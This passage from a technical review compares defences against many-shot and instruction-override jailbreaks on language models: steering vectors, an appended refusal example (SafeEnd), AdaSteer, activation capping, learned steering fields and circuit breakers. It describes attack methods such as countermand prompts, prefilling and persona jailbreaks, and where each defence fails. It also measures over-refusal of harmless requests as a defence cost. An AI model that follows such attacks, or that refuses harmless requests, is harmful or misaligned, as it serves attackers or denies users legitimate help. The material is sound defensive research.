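ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If *w* = (2, 0) and *h* = (3, 1), then *h*·*w* is 6 and ‖*w*‖² is 4, so the step subtracts 1.5*w* and leaves (0, 1). If the prompt had pushed the activation ten times as far, to (30, 1), the step would subtract ten times as much and still leave (0, 1). The step doesn't change an activation of (−3, 1), which already points away from the concept.

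Nulling is a state-dependent intervention, and in theory it should work far better against a many-shot attack than a fixed push does. Suppose a linear classifier computes the log odds of the behaviour along a direction *w*, as in the derivation by Bigelow and colleagues. Nulling replaces *w*·*h* with zero whenever it is positive, so the log odds cannot rise above the classifier's constant term, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. This limit holds only if the behaviour depends on that one direction at that one layer. Later layers may rebuild the concept from directions that nulling leaves unchanged.

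Wu and colleagues did not test this under attack. They used the nulling step only to train the vector. To suppress a concept at test time, they added *w* with a negative strength, the best-scoring value from a fixed list. Their attack results therefore concern a fixed intervention, as described by the additive formula. In side experiments on ordinary steering, they let the strength vary from token to token, in one version according to a probe, and found negligible gains.

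### Instruction attacks on formatting rules

The experiments used four open models from Google: Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion. The suppression score is the harmonic mean of three marks, each from 0 to 2, for keeping the concept out, following the instruction and writing fluently. The score is zero if any mark is zero, so a model cannot score well by producing gibberish.

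When users simply asked for a forbidden AxBench topic, the written instruction did better than the vector on every model. On Gemma-3-12B, the instruction scored 1.297 and the vector 1.035. On Gemma-3-27B, the scores were 1.258 and 1.031.

For the attacks, Wu and colleagues switched from topics to 20 formatting rules, such as adding at least four hashtags, using only capital letters or answering only in Spanish. The user tries to make the model follow a rule while the defender tries to prevent it, and simple programs check whether the answer follows the rule. Safety training doesn't teach models to refuse any of these formats, so the experiments test whether writing habits can be suppressed, and the results apply to harmful compliance only by analogy.

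In the first attack, the user asks for the format, tells the model it is unsafe, and orders it to ignore any later instructions against that format. The table compares this attack with a plain request for the same format. The vectors act at layer 20 in the 9B model, layer 22 in the 12B and layer 24 in the 27B.

| Defence | 9B, plain | 9B, attack | 12B, plain | 12B, attack | 27B, plain | 27B, attack |
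|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the user's text | 0.924 | 0.561 | 0.769 | 0.427 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
| System prompt after the user's text | 1.220 | 0.320 | 0.815 | 0.171 | 0.815 | 0.135 |
| Vector, RePS training | 1.124 | 0.952 | 1.104 | 0.870 | 0.960 | 0.734 |
| Vector, ordinary training | 1.198 | 0.873 | 1.041 | 0.728 | 0.969 | 0.700 |

The attack lowered the RePS vector's score by 15% to 24% and the appended system prompt's score by 74% to 83%. The written instructions also did worse on larger models. Wu and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following, because a model that reliably obeys its system prompt also reliably obeys a user who tells it to stop. If they are right, written rules may become easier to override as models improve, although four models from two generations are weak evidence of a trend.

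Most of this robustness comes from acting inside the model rather than from the two-way objective. A vector trained in the ordinary way, to make answers containing the concept more likely, did nearly as well. The two vectors' scores differed by 0.034 on the 27B model, while steering scores differed by as much as 0.05 between repeated runs of the same configuration. The choice of layer mattered more. At layer 31 of the 9B model, the RePS vector scored 0.518 under attack, below the prepended system prompt's 0.561, so the vector's advantage depends on which layer it is applied to.

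The attack's design also favours the vector. It includes an order to ignore the instructions that follow, which targets the system prompt appended after the request, and that prompt did worst of all. Nothing in the attack targets the vector. The table therefore shows that arguing against written rules can defeat them, and that the same argument has much less effect on a change to the activations. It doesn't show how well the vector would withstand an attack aimed at it as directly.

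In one sample output, a user asks, in capitals, for instructions on wrapping a present, written only in capital letters. With the vector in place, Gemma-3-12B's response introduces a guide "using all capital letters" but gives it in ordinary mixed case. The vector suppressed the format, but the response still began by agreeing to the request, which suggests that the suppression may not carry over to harmful requests. Blocking those would require keeping the content itself out of the response, since instructions for a weapon would be no safer in a different style.

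The results also varied by rule. The vector worked well against other languages, emojis and exclamation marks, but poorly against the past tense, the passive voice and double line breaks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first group lies further from what the model writes by default, which gives training more to learn from. Harmful compliance is also far from a safety-trained model's default, which gives some reason to hope that a vector could suppress it.

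### The many-shot comparison

The second attack follows the many-shot method of Anil and colleagues, with up to 200 demonstrations on Gemma-3-12B. To break the rule against hashtags, for instance, the prompt opens with an order to ignore any previous instruction. Questions about chess, core exercises and laptops follow, each with an answer that ends in a string of hashtags. The last question asks for four hashtags, and the prompt closes with an order to ignore any following instruction. Because the attack mixes demonstrations with direct commands, its success doesn't measure imitation alone.

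Wu and colleagues compared the RePS vector with four versions of the written defence, some placed before the user's text and some after it. As the number of demonstrations grew, the vector did much better than the prepended system prompt and about as well as the appended one. They plot the results without printing values, so the gaps are hard to state more precisely. Adding demonstrations did not further reduce the steered model's fluency or how well it followed instructions.

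In a conference summary, Wu and colleagues claim that internal suppression outperforms system prompts as context length grows, but they do not mention appended system prompts. An appendix to the paper describes these as performing best against many-shot attacks.

They object to appending the safety text because the model can leak it. In an example with 200 demonstrations, Gemma-3-27B restated the hidden guideline before it answered, and they call this behaviour common when the system prompt comes last. This matters to a company with confidential instructions, and an attacker who reads the guideline can write a better instruction to override it. The problem is smaller if the appended text contains nothing worth hiding.

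Wu and colleagues explain in a footnote that, because the prompts were so long, they applied the vector only to the last 100 tokens before the answer and to the answer itself. The model therefore processed nearly all the demonstrations without steering. The prepended system prompt came up to 200 exchanges before the answer, so the two defences differ in position as well as in kind. The appended system prompt, which was also close to the answer, performed about as well as the vector.

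### One refusal placed last

Work on harmful requests has since considerably strengthened the case for well-placed text. In 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed SafeEnd, a defence that adds the same exchange after the user's request for every model and every attack. In the exchange, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant declines in two short sentences. Adding it requires no training and no access to activations.

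With 32 harmful demonstrations, SafeEnd cut the success rate of the many-shot attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.5% to 4.2% on HarmBench. On AdvBench, a second set of harmful requests, it cut the rate from 74.8% to 4.5%. Two methods that retrain the model, MTSA and MUSE, lowered the HarmBench rate only to 28.0% and 25.0%. Another text defence, which puts ten examples of safe behaviour into the prompt, left the rate at 55.0%. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the attack was already weak, SafeEnd lowered the rate from just over 10% to between 4% and 5%.

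A few dozen tokens of text kept protecting the models as the attack grew. From 32 to 256 demonstrations, the success rate stayed at or below about 4.2% on Llama, 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3. In terms of the earlier power law, this looks like a flat slope, but a slow rise in the probability of a harmful answer could go undetected at success rates this low.

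The undefended baseline is less certain than the defended figures. In the paper by Chen and colleagues, the main table and the text disagree on Qwen's rate at 32 demonstrations (39.5% or 22.0%). They also disagree on the number of demonstrations at which Llama's rate is 63.5%, which the text gives as 64. Even from 22.0%, a fall to 3.5% for Qwen would be large.

The appended refusal did little harm to ordinary use. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.1 to 77.8. On XSTest, which consists of harmless requests that look dangerous, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, while the MUSE training raised it to 28.0%. The worst result was on OKTest, another set of harmless questions, where Qwen's refusal rate doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%.

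Chen and colleagues also moved the same exchange to other places in the prompt. The table gives the success rates of the 32-shot attack and the multi-turn Crescendo attack on Llama.

| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench, many-shot | HarmBench, Crescendo | AdvBench, many-shot | AdvBench, Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 86.2% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
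| Middle of the context | 42.5% | 55.8% | 51.2% | 63.0% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

The wording is the same in every row, so position accounts for nearly all of the effect. This fits the 2024 results of Anil and colleagues, who found that refusals placed before the prompt helped hardly at all, while a pair of warnings, one of them at the end, helped a great deal.

### Where the effect can arise

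The explanation that Chen and colleagues give for SafeEnd does not fit these results. They treat the harmful demonstrations as a kind of temporary fine-tuning, which moves the activation of the request out of the region where the model refuses. The refusal example is supposed to act as one large step of fine-tuning in the opposite direction. Writing *Z*(*x*) for the activation at the request *x*, they add the two shifts:

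$$\Delta Z(x) \;\approx\; \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x) + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

Llama and Qwen use causal attention, so the vector for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. SafeEnd puts its example after the request, so the example cannot change any activation at the request, and Δ*Z*_safe(*x*) is exactly zero. The example therefore cannot move those activations back into the region of refusal.

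The placement test further weakens this explanation. The example helped least at the start and in the middle of the context, where it comes before the request and can change the request's activations. The derivation also sums the effects of the demonstrations without regard to their order, so it doesn't explain why the last position should differ from the others.

The effect must therefore arise at later positions, in the tokens of the example and the answer. When the model starts to write, it can draw on the harmful demonstrations, the request and the refusal, and the refusal is the most recent. One could keep the theory by redefining *Z*(*x*) as the activation at the point where the answer begins. The appended example could affect that activation, but this would not explain why recency matters. Chen and colleagues measured activations only without the defence, so they have no direct evidence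 that SafeEnd reverses the shift at any position.

The example may prompt the model to use a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that it still has, although no experiment has yet isolated this effect. This seems more likely than the simpler explanation that the model copies the last exchange, as it would any recent pattern. Copying alone would make it refuse harmless requests too, and it rarely does. The mathematics scores are also evidence against the model confusing which request it should answer, at least in ordinary use.

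The faulty explanation doesn't change the measured success rates, but it makes predictions from them less reliable. If the defence works because the refusal is the most recent thing in the context, an attacker might try to make the refusal seem irrelevant, for example by telling the model beforehand that the next exchange is a sample to skip. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but used four existing attacks. One of them, X-Teaming, adjusts to the model's replies over several turns, and SafeEnd reduced its success to zero on all four models in the main test. But none of the attackers knew about the appended text or tried to counter it, and Chen and colleagues leave more adaptive adversaries to future work.

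### How much of the advantage comes from position

Against many-shot prompts, the vector that Wu and colleagues tested beat a safety instruction at the start of the context but roughly tied with one at the end. Placement also mattered in the SafeEnd results on harmful requests, where moving one example from the start to the end cut the attack success rate from 58.0% to 4.2%. If the only concern is a growing number of demonstrations, these experiments provide no evidence that a vector would do better than a refusal placed after the request. The refusal also works on models available to the defender only through an API.

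Against an explicit countermand, however, the internal method does have an advantage of its own. On Gemma-3-12B, the vector scored 0.870, about twice the score of the written instruction placed at the start. Moving the instruction to the end lowered its score, so poor placement cannot explain the gap. The test covered only formatting rules, though, and the attack was written against text.

In both attacks, the user told Gemma-3-12B to ignore the instructions that followed, yet the appended system prompt fell to 0.171 in the first attack and did about as well as the steering vector in the second. The written defences in the many-shot test may have included worked examples as well as instructions, and an order to ignore instructions may work less well against examples. If so, SafeEnd, which consists only of an example, could be harder to override than the system prompts that Wu and colleagues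 defeated. Running their first attack with harmful requests against SafeEnd and, for comparison, a steering vector trained on refusal would test this.

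## The view that the correction should grow as the context pulls harder

A fixed steering vector applies the same size of correction to a recipe request as to a 256-shot jailbreak. Some researchers think the size should instead depend on how far the prompt has moved the model's activations. In principle, such a correction could keep pace with an attack as the attacker adds demonstrations. Three designs of this kind have reduced the success of many jailbreaks, but they were not tested against many-shot attacks in the papers that introduced them.

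### Too weak for some prompts, too strong for others

In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) make two objections to steering at a fixed strength. The first is that a strength that stops one attack may do nothing against another. They tested earlier steering defences on seven kinds of jailbreak. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fixed-strength method called Jailbreak Antidote stopped all GCG attacks, which add an optimised string of characters to the request, but only 3% of ReNeLLM attacks, which disguise the request as a task such as tidying up a LaTeX table. Results also varied between models. Another fixed-strength method, Surgical, stopped 79% of attacks on Gemma-2-9B but 40% on Qwen, which stopped 41% with no defence.

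The second objection is that harmless requests get the same push as harmful ones. In the detective-novel example, a push towards discretion strong enough to withstand a hundred demonstrations also applies when a user asks for a summary of the first chapter. Researchers call such unnecessary refusals over-refusal and measure them with test sets such as XSTest and OKTest. The two objections compound each other, because a defender who strengthens the push to stop the worst attack also strengthens it for every other user.

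### AdaSteer

AdaSteer sets the strength of the push separately for each prompt. Its first step is to find a rejection direction, the difference of means between harmful requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it answers. Zhao and colleagues needed only 15 requests of each kind for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A prompt's position along this direction is

$$\text{pos}_{RD} = (h - \mu_{\text{answered}})\cdot d_{RD}$$

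where μ is the mean for the harmful requests that the model answers. Positive values lie towards refusal and negative values lie away from it.

Zhao and colleagues then steered harmful prompts that had got past the model, and recorded how strong the push had to be before the model refused. Prompts at more negative positions needed a stronger push, a pattern they call the rejection law. They fitted it with

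$$\lambda_r = w_r\,\text{pos}_{RD} + b_r$$

where *w*ᵣ is negative. They describe this as logistic regression, but the formula is a straight line, which they cut off at an upper and a lower limit.

This rule cannot distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. On Llama, the GCG attacks that succeeded had an average position of −26, while ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, averaged −51. AutoDAN attacks, which use an algorithm to evolve fluent jailbreak prompts, averaged −75. A defence that used only this direction would apply a slightly larger correction to ordinary requests than to GCG attacks.

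AdaSteer therefore also measures a harmfulness direction, the difference between the mean activations of harmless and harmful requests that the model answers. On Llama, the harmless test sets averaged between +6 and +18 along it, and the jailbreaks between −13 and −26. According to the harmfulness law, the further a request lies on the harmless side, the more compliance steering it should get. Zhao and colleagues fitted a second line for this strength, λ_c, and applied both corrections at every layer and token:

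$$h \;\leftarrow\; h + \lambda_r\,v_{RD} + \lambda_c\,v_{HD}$$

AdaSteer measures activations along two directions but moves them along only one. Its formula for *v*_HD projects the harmfulness direction onto the rejection direction, so *v*_HD is a multiple of *d*_RD. The harmfulness measurement therefore determines how much of the push towards refusal to cancel.

The table shows the average share of jailbreaks that each model refused and of harmless requests that it fully answered, both judged by GPT-4o.

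| Model | Jailbreaks refused, undefended | Jailbreaks refused, AdaSteer | Harmless answered, undefended | Harmless answered, AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 91.9% | 94.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 91.7% | 95.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 92.8% |

Two of the three models answered more harmless requests with the defence than without it. General answer quality hardly changed. The defended models won between 48% and 50% of comparisons with their undefended versions, where 50% means equal quality.

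Most of the benefit to harmless users came from the second reading. When Zhao and colleagues removed the compliance correction from Llama, the model still refused 91.6% of jailbreaks, but the share of harmless OKTest requests it answered fell from 98.4% to 66.4%. To prevent over-refusal, the defence therefore needed a sign of whether the request was harmful, as well as a strength that varied with the prompt. That sign is less reliable on some models. On Qwen, harmless requests and jailbreaks had similar positions along the harmfulness direction, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the good result there to further tuning.

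None of the seven attacks was many-shot, and no experiment varied the number of demonstrations. The limits on λᵣ would matter in such a test, because once a long attack has moved the activation far enough to reach the upper limit, the correction stays the same size as more demonstrations are added. Zhao and colleagues set the limits because more extreme values add nothing and can make the model's output break down.

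### Activation capping

Activation capping does nothing until an activation leaves a set range, then moves it back to the edge of that range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Assistant Axis* to keep a model in its usual character as a helpful assistant. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the mean of the fully played roles from the mean for the model's default behaviour, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Higher values along it mean the model is closer to its usual character.

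At each chosen layer, the update is

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

where *v* is the axis and τ the threshold. If *v* has length 1 and τ is 5, the update raises a projection ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ of 2 or −20 to 5 and leaves a projection of 8 as it is.

Strictly speaking, this rule sets a floor. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses "cap" for an upper limit on a projection and "floor" for a lower one. Reversing the direction turns one into the other, so a floor on the assistant direction is a cap on the opposite direction. The nulling step in RePS training is a cap with the threshold at zero.

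Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, applying the cap at every token. Capping only one layer had little useful effect, so they tried several ranges of layers, along with four thresholds. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the recorded projections.

The attacks were 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to be someone likely to comply, such as an extremist, and then ask a harmful question. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. Without any defence, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a cut of that size would leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and capability tests on which they report results, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

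The cap caused no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved the scores. The evaluation did not include an over-refusal benchmark. This omission matters because the threshold lies close to the average projection of the model's normal responses, so the cap probably alters many ordinary activations, though usually by a small amount.

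The correction may cause fewer refusals than other methods, one reason being that the axis captures character rather than refusal. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant end of the axis with a constant push, the models usually engaged with harmful questions but gave harmless answers. Asked for ways to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, the steered Llama suggested boycotts and reports to regulators, while the unsteered model suggested vandalism and cyberattacks.

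Lu and colleagues replayed several long conversations with the cap in place, but did not test capping against demonstrations. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress had gradually drawn Llama, without the cap, into encouraging suicidal thoughts. The capped model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. This is some evidence that capping works as a context grows, but the conversations changed in content as well as length, so they do not show how the effect depends on the amount of evidence in the context.

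### A learned steering field

AdaSteer and capping both use directions that researchers picked out beforehand. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, train a small neural network to choose the direction for each activation. (They are a different group from the one behind SafeEnd.) The network computes a potential, *f*(*h*), which works like height on a map. Training gives refusal activations high ground and other activations low ground, and the defence moves an activation uphill in small steps:

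$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla f\big(h^{(k)}\big)$$

The gradient ∇*f* points in the direction of steepest ascent, η sets the step size, and the defence takes 20 steps. Where *f* is flat, the gradient is zero and the activation does not change. Training is therefore meant to make *f* flat around harmless activations and steep around jailbroken ones.

To avoid training on known attacks, Chen, Wang and colleagues simulate the jailbroken activations. They start from the activation of a harmful request that the model refuses, and add a direction that changes the model's behaviour. They find these directions by searching for changes at an early layer that cause large, consistent shifts at a later one. Of 512 directions, an average of 148 per prompt made Llama-3-8B comply with the harmful request. For Mistral-7B, the average was 267.

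Training then alternates between attack and defence. The inner step searches for simulated jailbreaks where the slope of *f* is shallowest, so the current defence would hardly move them. The outer step trains the network to steepen the slope there, while a heavy penalty keeps it nearly flat around harmless activations.

An experiment with AlphaSteer, an earlier method that learns its correction from examples of jailbreaks, shows why the researchers wanted to avoid relying on such examples. They trained AlphaSteer on some attacks, tested it on others, and scored the harmfulness of the answers with StrongReject. One of the attacks was PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting the request. On Mistral, the harmfulness score under PAIR was between 36% and 38% for versions trained without it, and 8% when the training data included it. So a correction that varies with the activation can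 still miss an attack that moves activations somewhere the training data did not cover.

The table compares the learned field with AlphaSteer trained on all six attack families in the test. Over-refusal is the share of borderline but harmless OR-Bench requests that the model refused.

| Model | Harm score, undefended | Harm score, AlphaSteer | Harm score, field | Over-refusal, undefended | Over-refusal, AlphaSteer | Over-refusal, field |
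|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.9% | 5.4% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 24.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.7% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 25.6% | 20.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 25.5% | 23.3% |

The field did about as well as AlphaSteer without being trained on any of the attacks, and no attack scored above 7.1% against it. It also held up fairly well against prompts optimised to defeat it. But it made Mistral refuse many more harmless requests, including about one borderline request in five, up from one in sixty. The true refusal rate may be higher, because the training data included 500 requests from OR-Bench, and the network may have learned to recognise that style of request. The loss of capability was smaller. Scores on GSM8K mathematics fell from 78.3% to 77.0% on Llama and from 89.9% to 85.9% on Qwen.

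Chen, Wang and colleagues also varied the number of uphill steps from 2 to 64. On all three models, more steps made attacks succeed less often but increased over-refusal, and safety improved little after about 16 to 32 steps. A defender using the field therefore still has to trade safety against over-refusal, as with a fixed push, but the trade-off is better than AlphaSteer's.

The "FewShot" attack, one of the six attack families, shows examples to an attacking model and gives the target model only the finished prompt. *HarmBench* (2024), the benchmark that supplies the attack, describes it as a method in which an attacking model generates test cases from examples. The method comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), which puts earlier successful prompts into the attacking model's context so that it will write similar ones. The low scores on this attack, between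 3.9% and 6.9%, therefore do not measure resistance to in-context demonstrations.

### What a cap would do to the scaling

Without measurements, we can only work out what a growing correction would achieve under the additive formula. The examples below use the earlier made-up constants, which give undefended log odds of −6 + √*N*.

Suppose a cap holds the log odds at or below −4:

$$\text{log odds} = \min\big(-6 + \sqrt{N},\; -4\big)$$

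The cap takes effect at four demonstrations, after which the probability stays at about 1.8% however many more the attacker adds. With the fixed push at *m* = −3, the probability starts much lower but reaches 50% at 144 demonstrations. The cap makes the slope zero beyond its threshold, which a fixed push cannot do.

As with nulling, this result depends on all the evidence passing through the direction that the defence controls. Suppose a fifth of it bypasses that direction. The cap then limits only the other four-fifths:

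$$\text{log odds} = \min\big(-6 + 0.8\sqrt{N},\; -4\big) + 0.2\sqrt{N}$$

Once the cap takes effect, the log odds are −4 + 0.2√*N*. They reach zero at 400 demonstrations, where the behaviour is back at even odds.

| Demonstrations | No defence | Fixed push, *m* = −3 | Cap, no bypass | Cap, one-fifth bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12% | 0.03% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| 64 | 88% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 8.3% |
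| 144 | 99.8% | 50% | 1.8% | 17% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 98% | 1.8% | 31% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.8% | 50% |

The leaky cap still outlasts the fixed push, but below 100 demonstrations the fixed push gives the lower probability of the behaviour. A defender who wants to keep that probability under 5% could do so up to about 82 demonstrations with the fixed push, but only up to about 27 with the leaky cap. A lower threshold would help, but would also alter more ordinary activations.

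The size of the leak matters a great deal. If a share ε of the evidence bypasses the cap, the crossover point is

$$N^* = \left(\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

for shares up to two-thirds, above which the cap does not delay the crossover at all. A leak of 10% puts the crossover at 1,600 demonstrations. A leak of one-third brings it down to 144, the same as for the fixed push, and a leak of one-half brings it down to 64. A cap that controls most of the attack's influence could therefore still be worse than the simple method it replaces.

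### Corrections with an upper limit

The corrections in AdaSteer and the learned field cannot keep growing, so neither behaves like a pure cap. Between its limits, AdaSteer's linear correction cancels a fixed share of the displacement, which would flatten the slope. If that share were half, the log odds in the example would be −6 + 0.5√*N*. Once λᵣ reached its upper limit, the slope would return to what it was without a defence.

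The learned field is limited too. Its training penalises gradients longer than 1, and on Llama-3-8B the defence takes 20 steps of size 0.05. If the gradient were never longer than 1, the defence could move the activation by at most one unit in total, however far the demonstrations had moved it. The training enforces the bound on the gradient only approximately, so the real limit may be somewhat higher.

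Such a limit caps robustness. In the example, a fixed push at *m* = −3 lowers the log odds by 6. A correction that can lower them by at most 6 cannot postpone the point of even odds past 144 demonstrations, however it varies below that limit. Its advantage over the fixed push is that it need not apply the full correction to harmless requests. The results for AdaSteer fit this description, since its clearest success was combining strong steering with few unnecessary refusals.

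Activation capping has no such built-in limit. When *N* is 400, the cap would have to remove 14 units of log odds to hold a four-fifths share of the evidence at the threshold. That is equivalent to a fixed push at *m* = −7, far outside the range in which fixed steering worked on the Dark Triad questions. A cap may work with larger corrections, because it returns the activation to a normal position on the axis, whereas a large fixed push can carry it well past any normal position. It is unknown whether a model still writes sensibly after such a correction.

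### Whether demonstrations would trigger the correction

The calculation shows that all three designs assume the context's influence on the answer passes through the directions the defence controls, at the layers where it controls them. If the influence passes through other directions or layers, the defence may measure a small displacement and apply a small correction while the attack succeeds.

This is a particular worry with demonstrations, because in the SafeEnd work they moved activations towards the region of benign prompts. The learned field is nearly flat there by design, so it might correct least when the attack is strongest. AdaSteer could even push the model towards compliance, because λ_c would rise if demonstrations moved a harmful request towards the harmless end of the harmfulness direction. However, the shift appeared in a two-dimensional projection and may not follow the directions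 these defences use.

Capping faces a different problem, because an attacker's demonstrations don't have to change the model's character. A model that politely explains how to pick a lock is still behaving like an assistant. Lu and colleagues found that practical how-to questions kept models near the assistant end of the axis, and that a model's position depended much more on the latest user message than on its previous position. A many-shot prompt made up of how-to questions, including the last one, might therefore never push the model past the threshold.

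One of their conversations shows that a normal position on the axis does not guarantee a safe answer. A jailbreak told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, and its projection fell. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the projection returned to the assistant range without any capping. The user then asked how to obtain a fake passport, and Qwen refused in only half of the repeated runs.

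## The view that harmful internal states should be rerouted whatever the prompt

AdaSteer, activation capping and the learned field correct activations while the model runs. Another approach changes the model's weights so that the internal states it needs to write harmful text no longer lead to that text. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, June 2024) called this mechanism a circuit breaker. If it works as intended, it shouldn't matter whether the prompt holds one demonstration or 256. Circuit breakers did very well against single prompts but much worse against conversations that build gradually towards a harmful request. Searches found no test of them against a growing number of demonstrations.

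### The premise

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can still produce the harmful answer if an attacker gets past the refusal. Adversarial training adds known attacks to the training data and often fails against new ones. Zou and colleagues argue that, whichever attack is used, a model that writes instructions for a weapon must pass through internal states that represent those instructions. They describe the representation behind a harmful output as "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it".

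If so, the defender needs to cover a set of harmful outputs and can ignore the many prompts that might lead to them. In the detective-novel example, the defender would collect passages that give endings away, without trying to list the ways a reader might ask for them. Zou and colleagues add that because a model writes its answer one token at a time, an attacker has to keep control at every step, while the defence can interrupt at any token.

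The argument assumes that a given harmful answer produces much the same internal states whatever text comes before it. That isn't guaranteed, because the activation at each token depends partly on earlier tokens, and the context may change the states too much for the assumption to hold.

### The two losses

Zou and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model and keep the original frozen for comparison. Let *h*(*x*) be the original model's activation on a text *x*, and *h*′(*x*) the copy's activation at the same layer. For a harmful text *x*ₛ, the rerouting loss is

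$$\mathcal{L}_s \;=\; \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h(x_s)\cdot h'(x_s)}{\lVert h(x_s)\rVert\,\lVert h'(x_s)\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two activations, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the original activation is (1, 0). The loss is 1 if the copy's activation is also (1, 0), about 0.71 if it is (1, 1), and 0 if it is (0, 1). The loss is also 0 for (−1, 0), because ReLU turns negative values into zero, so training can't reduce the loss further once the activations are perpendicular.

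For a text *x*ᵣ on which the model should behave as before, the retain loss is the distance between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r \;=\; \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r)\rVert_2$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two. At step *t* out of *T*,

$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

Here α is a constant unrelated to the slope of the power law. All the weight is on the rerouting loss at the start, and each loss has a weight of α/2 by the end.

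Unlike a steering vector, which pushes towards a chosen behaviour, the rerouting loss only pushes the copy's activations away from their original direction, so they can end up anywhere perpendicular to it. This is why a tripped circuit breaker often produces gibberish instead of a polite refusal. Zou and colleagues also tried sending harmful activations to a chosen target. With one fixed random direction as the target, training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed to converge. Using a new random vector at each step worked, but attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

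Training took only 150 steps of 16 examples each, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained small add-on matrices, known as LoRA adapters, in layers 0 to 20.

### The training text

For the harmful examples, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored model write short harmful requests and answers. They discarded any that closely resembled the behaviours in HarmBench, which they used for testing. The retain examples came from UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, and from XSTest.

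Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so a harmful request at the start of a training example can put it into a refusing state. Rerouting that state would damage the model's refusals and leave its harmful states intact. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers with the requests removed, which lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the retain set. This preserved more of the model's general ability but made it less robust, since the average success rate without those refusals was 0.6%.

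Covering the harmful outputs also took work. Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm. Each model resisted its own category well, but its resistance to the others depended on how close they were to its training text. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

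### Attacks absent from training

The table gives the share of HarmBench requests on which attacks succeeded before and after rerouting. It includes six of the main test's ten conditions and the average over all ten.

| Attack | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
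| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised input vectors | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering towards compliance | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

None of these attacks appeared in the training data, although Zou and colleagues chose their settings using attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. The premise gets its clearest support from the prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as an agreement to help. Refusal training usually can't stop an answer that has begun this way, and the original Llama finished the harmful answer 84.9% of the time. The rerouted model did so 3.3% of the time, which is what we would expect if the defence acts on the answer and not on the decision to answer.

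The last two attacks go beyond what a text-only attacker can do. One optimises the vectors that enter the first layer, which need not correspond to real words, and the other steers the activations directly. Circuit breakers resisted both fairly well, so their later failure against ordinary conversation is more surprising.

The defence did little harm to other users in these tests. Llama's score on MT-Bench, which rates answers to general instructions out of 10, fell from 8.05 to 8.00. On 500 real, non-toxic user requests, its refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

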